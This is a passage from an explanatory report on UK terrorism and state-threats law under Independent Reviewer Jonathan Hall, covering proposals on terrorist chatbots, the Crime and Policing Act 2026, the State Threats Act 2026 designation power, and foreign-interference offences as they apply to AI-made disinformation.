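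He nevertheless argued that Parliament had been slow to respond when the internet changed terrorism, and should not repeat the mistake. The internet had revealed many isolated people, including children, who might be especially vulnerable to a patient and friendly chatbot. A new offence would also send a signal to technology companies, and he did not want to rely on their goodwill. He had credited the leading developers with working on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values), but he warned in the annex that such promises "may not be honoured in the face of increased competition".

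Hall's case was therefore mainly precautionary. He suggested that even if Parliament did not legislate, it would be useful to work out how the law could change if the need arose. On the evidence he had in 2024, this was the stronger part of his argument.

### The government's response

Mahmood accepted the recommendation in December 2025 but did not promise a new offence. She agreed that terrorism law was hard to apply to AI developers and data engineers, and said the Home Office would include Hall's idea in its wider plans for AI legislation. Those plans also had to support the growth of the AI industry.

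The government then chose to regulate AI services. The Online Safety Act covers search engines and services where users share content with each other, so it did not clearly cover standalone chatbots. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reported that on 16 February 2026 ministers promised to make chatbot providers subject to the Act's duties on illegal content. Two weeks later they proposed a new clause for the Crime and Policing Bill that would let them amend any part of the Act by regulations, to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit serious offences.

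Hall responded the next day in *Round 2* (2026), a note on online safety regulation. He accepted that Acts of Parliament might be too slow for the technology. But each House would get a single vote on regulations it could not amend, perhaps with little independent information about their effects. He also pointed out that the clause would not itself ban AI tools designed to create illegal content. The Bill banned possession of such tools only where they generated images of child sexual abuse. The new power was so wide, however, that ministers might be able to use it to create criminal offences, and he suggested ruling that out.

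On 18 March the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. In *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, RPC expected the government to oppose the change in the Commons. The Bill became law on 29 April.

Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists the chatbot offence as part of the Act, but Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* mentions only new offences for AI generators of intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Neither describes an offence aimed at programs designed to stir up hatred, so Hall's proposal does not appear to have become law.

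The Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains the power to regulate AI services, without the exclusion Hall wanted. The power covers AI-generated terrorism content, but the definition comes from the Online Safety Act and depends on existing terrorism offences. That definition alone would leave the closed loop outside the rules. But ministers can change it by regulations, and can also require companies to deal with the use of their services to commit or facilitate terrorism offences. Such requirements could cover a companion chatbot like Sarai, which the offence Hall proposed probably could not. The government must report to Parliament on its progress by 31 December 2026 unless it has already published draft regulations.

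### Two unfinished projects

The government also asked Hall to review section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006, the offence of encouraging terrorism. The *Terms of Reference* (2026), dated June, covered how prosecutors had used the offence, how it should work online and whether it needed to change. They did not mention AI, but the offence is central to the problem of chatbots because it requires someone to publish a statement to the public. In the AI annex, Hall had warned that extending it to private communications would have far-reaching and possibly undesirable consequences. The review does not appear to have been published. In late November 2026, after he had left the post, the Independent Reviewer's website still carried his request for views and listed no report.

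His final annual report does not appear to have been published either. In April 2026 Hall announced that its theme would be the digital side of terrorism and counter-terrorism, because "slow law lags behind fast tech". His Manchester speech that July suggests how his thinking was developing. He argued that governments should judge online threats by whether they manipulate people's emotions. He considered disinformation a much less useful test, because officials in a free country cannot reliably decide what is true. He also said it was no longer enough to call something problematic and ask for further study.

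Emotional manipulation describes the danger of a friendly, always available chatbot better than a test based on illegal content does, but manipulation would be hard to define in a criminal offence. If Hall delivered his draft at his usual time and ministers took as long to publish it as the previous one, the report would appear around April 2027.

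## What did the state threats role add, and how did his tenure end?

Hall's second post gave him a newer, largely untested body of law to review. After officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, carried out a chemical weapons attack in Salisbury in 2018, the government decided that its existing laws on terrorism and official secrets were inadequate against hostile states. The National Security Act 2023 updated the law on spying and created offences of sabotage, foreign interference, taking trade secrets and assisting a foreign intelligence service. It also lets police hold suspects for up to 14 days before charge, with a judge's approval, and lets the Home Secretary impose restrictions modelled on TPIMs.

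The Act requires an annual independent review so that Parliament can judge whether the powers go too far or not far enough. James Cleverly, then Home Secretary, appointed Hall as the first reviewer in February 2024. Hall had given evidence to MPs on the Bill in July 2022 (Parallel Parliament's *National Security Bill (First sitting) Debate*). On his appointment he called the Act "a major and innovative response to state threats" (Counter Terror Business).

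The work differed from his terrorism reviews because the 2023 Act has no central definition equivalent to "terrorism". It lists types of hostile act instead, and most of its offences depend on a "foreign power condition". A person meets this condition by acting for a foreign state, or by intending to benefit one that knows nothing about it. Hall also had much less data, because the Home Office publishes quarterly figures on terrorism powers but had none for state threats. Officials told him they were nervous about revealing the UK's capabilities to its adversaries.

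### Powers at the border

The post also covered Schedule 3 to the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019, which Parliament modelled on Schedule 7. Police can question travellers for up to six hours and examine their phones, again without needing any suspicion. The purpose of Schedule 3 questioning is to find out whether someone appears to be involved in "hostile activity" for, or in the interests of, another state.

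Hall (2025) explained in *State Threats Legislation in 2024*, his first annual report on the subject, that an officer using Schedule 7 must at least have in mind that the traveller may be to blame for something. Schedule 3, by contrast, also applies to people who have no idea that their activity is hostile, even if the state that benefits is equally unaware. Hall's examples included the developer of an encrypted app that would make it harder for British intelligence agencies to monitor communications, and a journalist carrying information that could embarrass the Prime Minister before treaty talks.

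He still saw good reasons for the power. Intelligence about foreign agents is often fragmentary, and requiring reasonable suspicion could prevent useful stops. In 2021, police used Schedule 3 to examine Yang Tengbo, a Chinese businessman who had cultivated Prince Andrew. They obtained significant evidence of Yang's links to the United Front Work Department, a Chinese state body involved in influence abroad. The government later used that evidence in the case over his exclusion from the UK. Hall reported that police used Schedule 3 less often than Schedule 7, but he could not give numbers.

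### Why a terrorism ban did not fit

Campaigners had long wanted the government to proscribe Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force central to the Iranian state's overseas operations. In December 2024, Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, asked Hall whether any tools in terrorism law should be adapted for use against foreign states. He answered in May 2025 with *Legislation to Address State-Based Security Threats to the United Kingdom*. He concluded that ministers could not lawfully proscribe a state body, and described using the Terrorism Act 2000 for this as "shopping in the wrong department".

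Hall inferred that Parliament had never meant the Act's definition of terrorism to cover states, because it had made no exception for lawful warfare or policing. If the definition did cover states, American soldiers fighting Islamic State and French police breaking up a riot would be committing terrorism. He also argued that proscription aims to eliminate an organisation, which a British minister has no clear right to do to part of another country's government. Because membership of a proscribed group is a crime, a ban could also criminalise a foreign army's conscripts.

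Hall acknowledged that no court had tested this interpretation. The legal scholar Clive Walker had argued against it in 2017. He noted, for example, that the definition does not expressly exclude states, and that while the 2000 Act was before Parliament, a minister had mentioned the Lockerbie bombing, which was the work of Libyan intelligence officers. Hall replied that none of Walker's points dealt with the implausible results. That is a strong answer, although a court could have tried to avoid those results by exempting lawful warfare and policing. Other countries, including the United States, had designated the IRGC under their terrorism laws, but Hall said those laws did not make membership an offence.

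He proposed a separate power to issue a Statutory Alert and Liability Threat Notice. With Parliament's approval, the Home Secretary could issue one against a foreign intelligence service, or another body that carried out intelligence activities to benefit a foreign state, if it had already been involved in hostile activity. Inviting support for the body or publicly displaying its insignia would become an offence, but membership would not.

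Hall thought a notice would warn petty criminals and others whom foreign states might pay to do their work, and would reduce the temptation to stretch terrorism law. Ministers had proscribed the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, in September 2023, but the ban depended on their assessment that Wagner was not part of the Russian state. If Hall was right about the law, Wagner could have escaped the ban by becoming part of the Russian state.

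He accepted that other countries might retaliate against British officials and the power could cast suspicion on people of certain nationalities. He advised against a general offence of encouraging state threats, because he saw no evidence that national security required it and thought it would intrude on debate about foreign policy. He also found a gap in the law on money held for future hostile acts, but said he was "unable to propose a convincing filler".

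### From proposal to law

The government published the National Security (State Threats) Bill on 9 June 2026, after a series of antisemitic attacks. A minister thanked Hall in the House of Lords and said the Bill "delivers on that proposal", according to Westminster Brief's *National Security (State Threats) Bill*. The Bill became law on 8 July as the National Security (State Threats) Act 2026. Defence Online (2026) reported that the Home Secretary must act without delay once she judges it necessary to designate a body.

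The Act largely follows Hall's design. The government's factsheet, *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026), listed new offences of supporting, assisting or obtaining material benefits from a designated body, and did not mention membership. But the designation power appears wider than the one he recommended. The Home Office says it covers bodies engaged in threat activity linked to a foreign power. Hall had considered a power against any body involved in such activity and rejected it as "far too wide", so he limited his version to bodies doing intelligence work.

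While the Bill was in the Lords, Hall raised a narrower problem in his *Note on Receipt of Information* (2026). The offence of obtaining a material benefit covers information, and prosecutors need not prove any harm to the UK. An aid agency that accepted a map of landmines from a designated body might therefore commit a crime. The Attorney General would have to approve any prosecution, but Hall thought the risk alone might unnerve an agency's trustees and banks. Bond, a network of aid organisations, shared the concern and had called for exemptions in its briefing for the debates, *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026).

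Hall opposed a broad humanitarian defence because hostile states could use aid work as cover. He suggested protecting people who had a reasonable excuse for accepting information, provided it concerned activity outside the UK. It is unclear whether Parliament adopted his amendment.

The first three designations came into force on 17 July, according to Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026*. They covered the IRGC, the Islamic Movement of Companions of the Right (IMCR) and the GRU Volunteer Corps, a group controlled by Russian military intelligence. No others appear to have followed by early December.

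The IMCR had claimed seven attacks in the UK, including an arson attack on four Jewish community ambulances in Golders Green in March. In *Support for IRGC outlawed in crackdown on foreign state proxies* (2026), the Home Office said members of the IRGC's Qods Force were behind the group. It also said the main practical effect of designation is that prosecutors no longer have to establish a link to a foreign power in every case, which had been difficult when a state hired criminals through intermediaries. Supporting or assisting a designated body carries up to 14 years in prison.

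### The reach of the 2023 Act

Hall's first annual report came out in December 2025, but he had drafted it soon after the Act came into force. He had few cases to examine, so most of his warnings rested on hypothetical examples. These show how far the Act's wording could extend, but not how police and prosecutors used it.

Many of the examples came from politics and journalism. A person who campaigns to arm Ukraine or return the Elgin Marbles to Greece may intend to benefit a foreign state, and so meet the foreign power condition. Meeting the condition is not an offence in itself, but it removes one barrier to prosecution. The spying offence has no public interest defence for whistleblowers. It can also cover leaked information with no official marking, if a journalist could reasonably be expected to realise that access to it should have been restricted.

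Hall was also concerned that the offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service was too broad as written. A person can commit it without intending to help, if they reasonably ought to know that their conduct is likely to do so. Hall thought this might cover an AI researcher who openly published code that was likely to help foreign spies hack British computers, or a climate activist whose campaign was likely to help them divide British society. He expected courts to interpret the offence more narrowly.

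The Act lets police order people, including protesters, away from the area next to a "prohibited place", such as a military base, if officers reasonably believe this is necessary to protect the UK's safety or interests. It does not say how far that area extends, and the police guidance was unpublished. Hall recommended a public code of practice that would make officers consider the right to protest.

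This was one of only three recommendations. In the other two, he asked the government to set a date for publishing statistics and to give the independent volunteers who visit terrorism suspects in custody the same formal role for people held under the 2023 Act. Mahmood (2025), in *Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation Report 2024*, promised a formal response.

Hall generally trusted prosecutors to avoid bad cases, and the Attorney General must approve any charge under the new offences. But he pointed out that these safeguards do not protect people from an unjustified arrest or search, or help editors and charity trustees who avoid lawful work because they fear an investigation. He also expected some of those guilty under the Act to be "weak, foolish, and inadequate individuals" rather than professional spies, and warned against treating them too harshly.

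### Foreign interference and AI-made disinformation

Foreign interference is the part of the 2023 Act most relevant to Hall's work on AI. He had concluded in his AI annex that terrorism law could not deal with divisive disinformation. The foreign interference offence requires no violence or terrorist cause, and prosecutors need not prove harm to national security. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

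To commit the offence, a defendant must meet the foreign power condition and engage in "prohibited conduct", meaning a crime, coercion or a deliberate misrepresentation. He must also intend his conduct to have an "interference effect", or be reckless about whether it will. Such effects include interfering with how someone votes, takes part in legal proceedings or exercises a human right in the UK.

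The offence can cover AI-made material that involves misrepresentation. Hall said that misrepresentation included deepfakes, and that foreign-backed troll farms could in future exploit large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The content itself can be true, because a lie about who is speaking can be enough. If a foreign state used AI to run hundreds of accounts posing as British voters, the people operating them could commit the offence while posting accurate news. This avoids one of the difficulties Hall had found with terrorist chatbots, because the deception lies in how a person uses the system and does not depend on predicting each sentence it writes.

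The offence has two large gaps. It does not cover purely domestic disinformation, however harmful, and making people distrust the authorities is not in itself an interference effect. Hall gave the example of Doppelganger, a network that was sanctioned in 2024 for spreading false rumours to undermine Ukraine and had reportedly also spread disinformation about the Royal Family. Prosecutors might be able to treat such material as part of a longer campaign, for instance to discourage people from voting, but they would need convincing evidence of the plan. Much of the social damage that worried Hall in his AI annex would therefore remain outside the criminal law.

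The offence could also cover legitimate work. A foreign-funded journalist who used a false identity to expose a corrupt official might satisfy all three elements. Hall warned police and prosecutors not to assume that a case was worth bringing just because all three were present.

Foreign interference is also a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, so platforms must take steps against it. Hall doubted this would achieve much. Few companies can trace a network of fake accounts to a foreign government, and he found Ofcom's guidance "little more than a bare repetition" of a complicated statute. He expected platforms to rely on their own rules against coordinated fake accounts, whether foreign or domestic. He was also dismayed that large platforms had made it harder for journalists and campaigners to study their data.

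### The handover

The Home Office announced Hall's successor on 16 November 2026. Mahmood said that Hall's "rigorous oversight and analysis have improved our laws and made our country safer". According to the Home Office, his recommendation led to the power to designate state-linked organisations. This specific claim is better evidence of his influence than Mahmood's tribute, because ministers usually praise departing officials.

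Hall called the role unique and important, thanked the people who had given him information, and said that after more than seven years it was "time for a fresh pair of eyes". He made no claims about his achievements. He had planned a second and final annual report on state threats that would examine the first prosecutions, but the Independent Reviewer's website still listed only the first report when he left.

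Rupert Jones, a former judge of the Upper Tribunal, took over both posts on 23 November. He had specialised in proceeds of crime and national security as a barrister and judge, and had sat on the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance and the intelligence agencies. He must report separately each year on terrorism and state threats. Because the 2026 Act added its offences to the National Security Act 2023, his reviews should also cover the power Hall had proposed.
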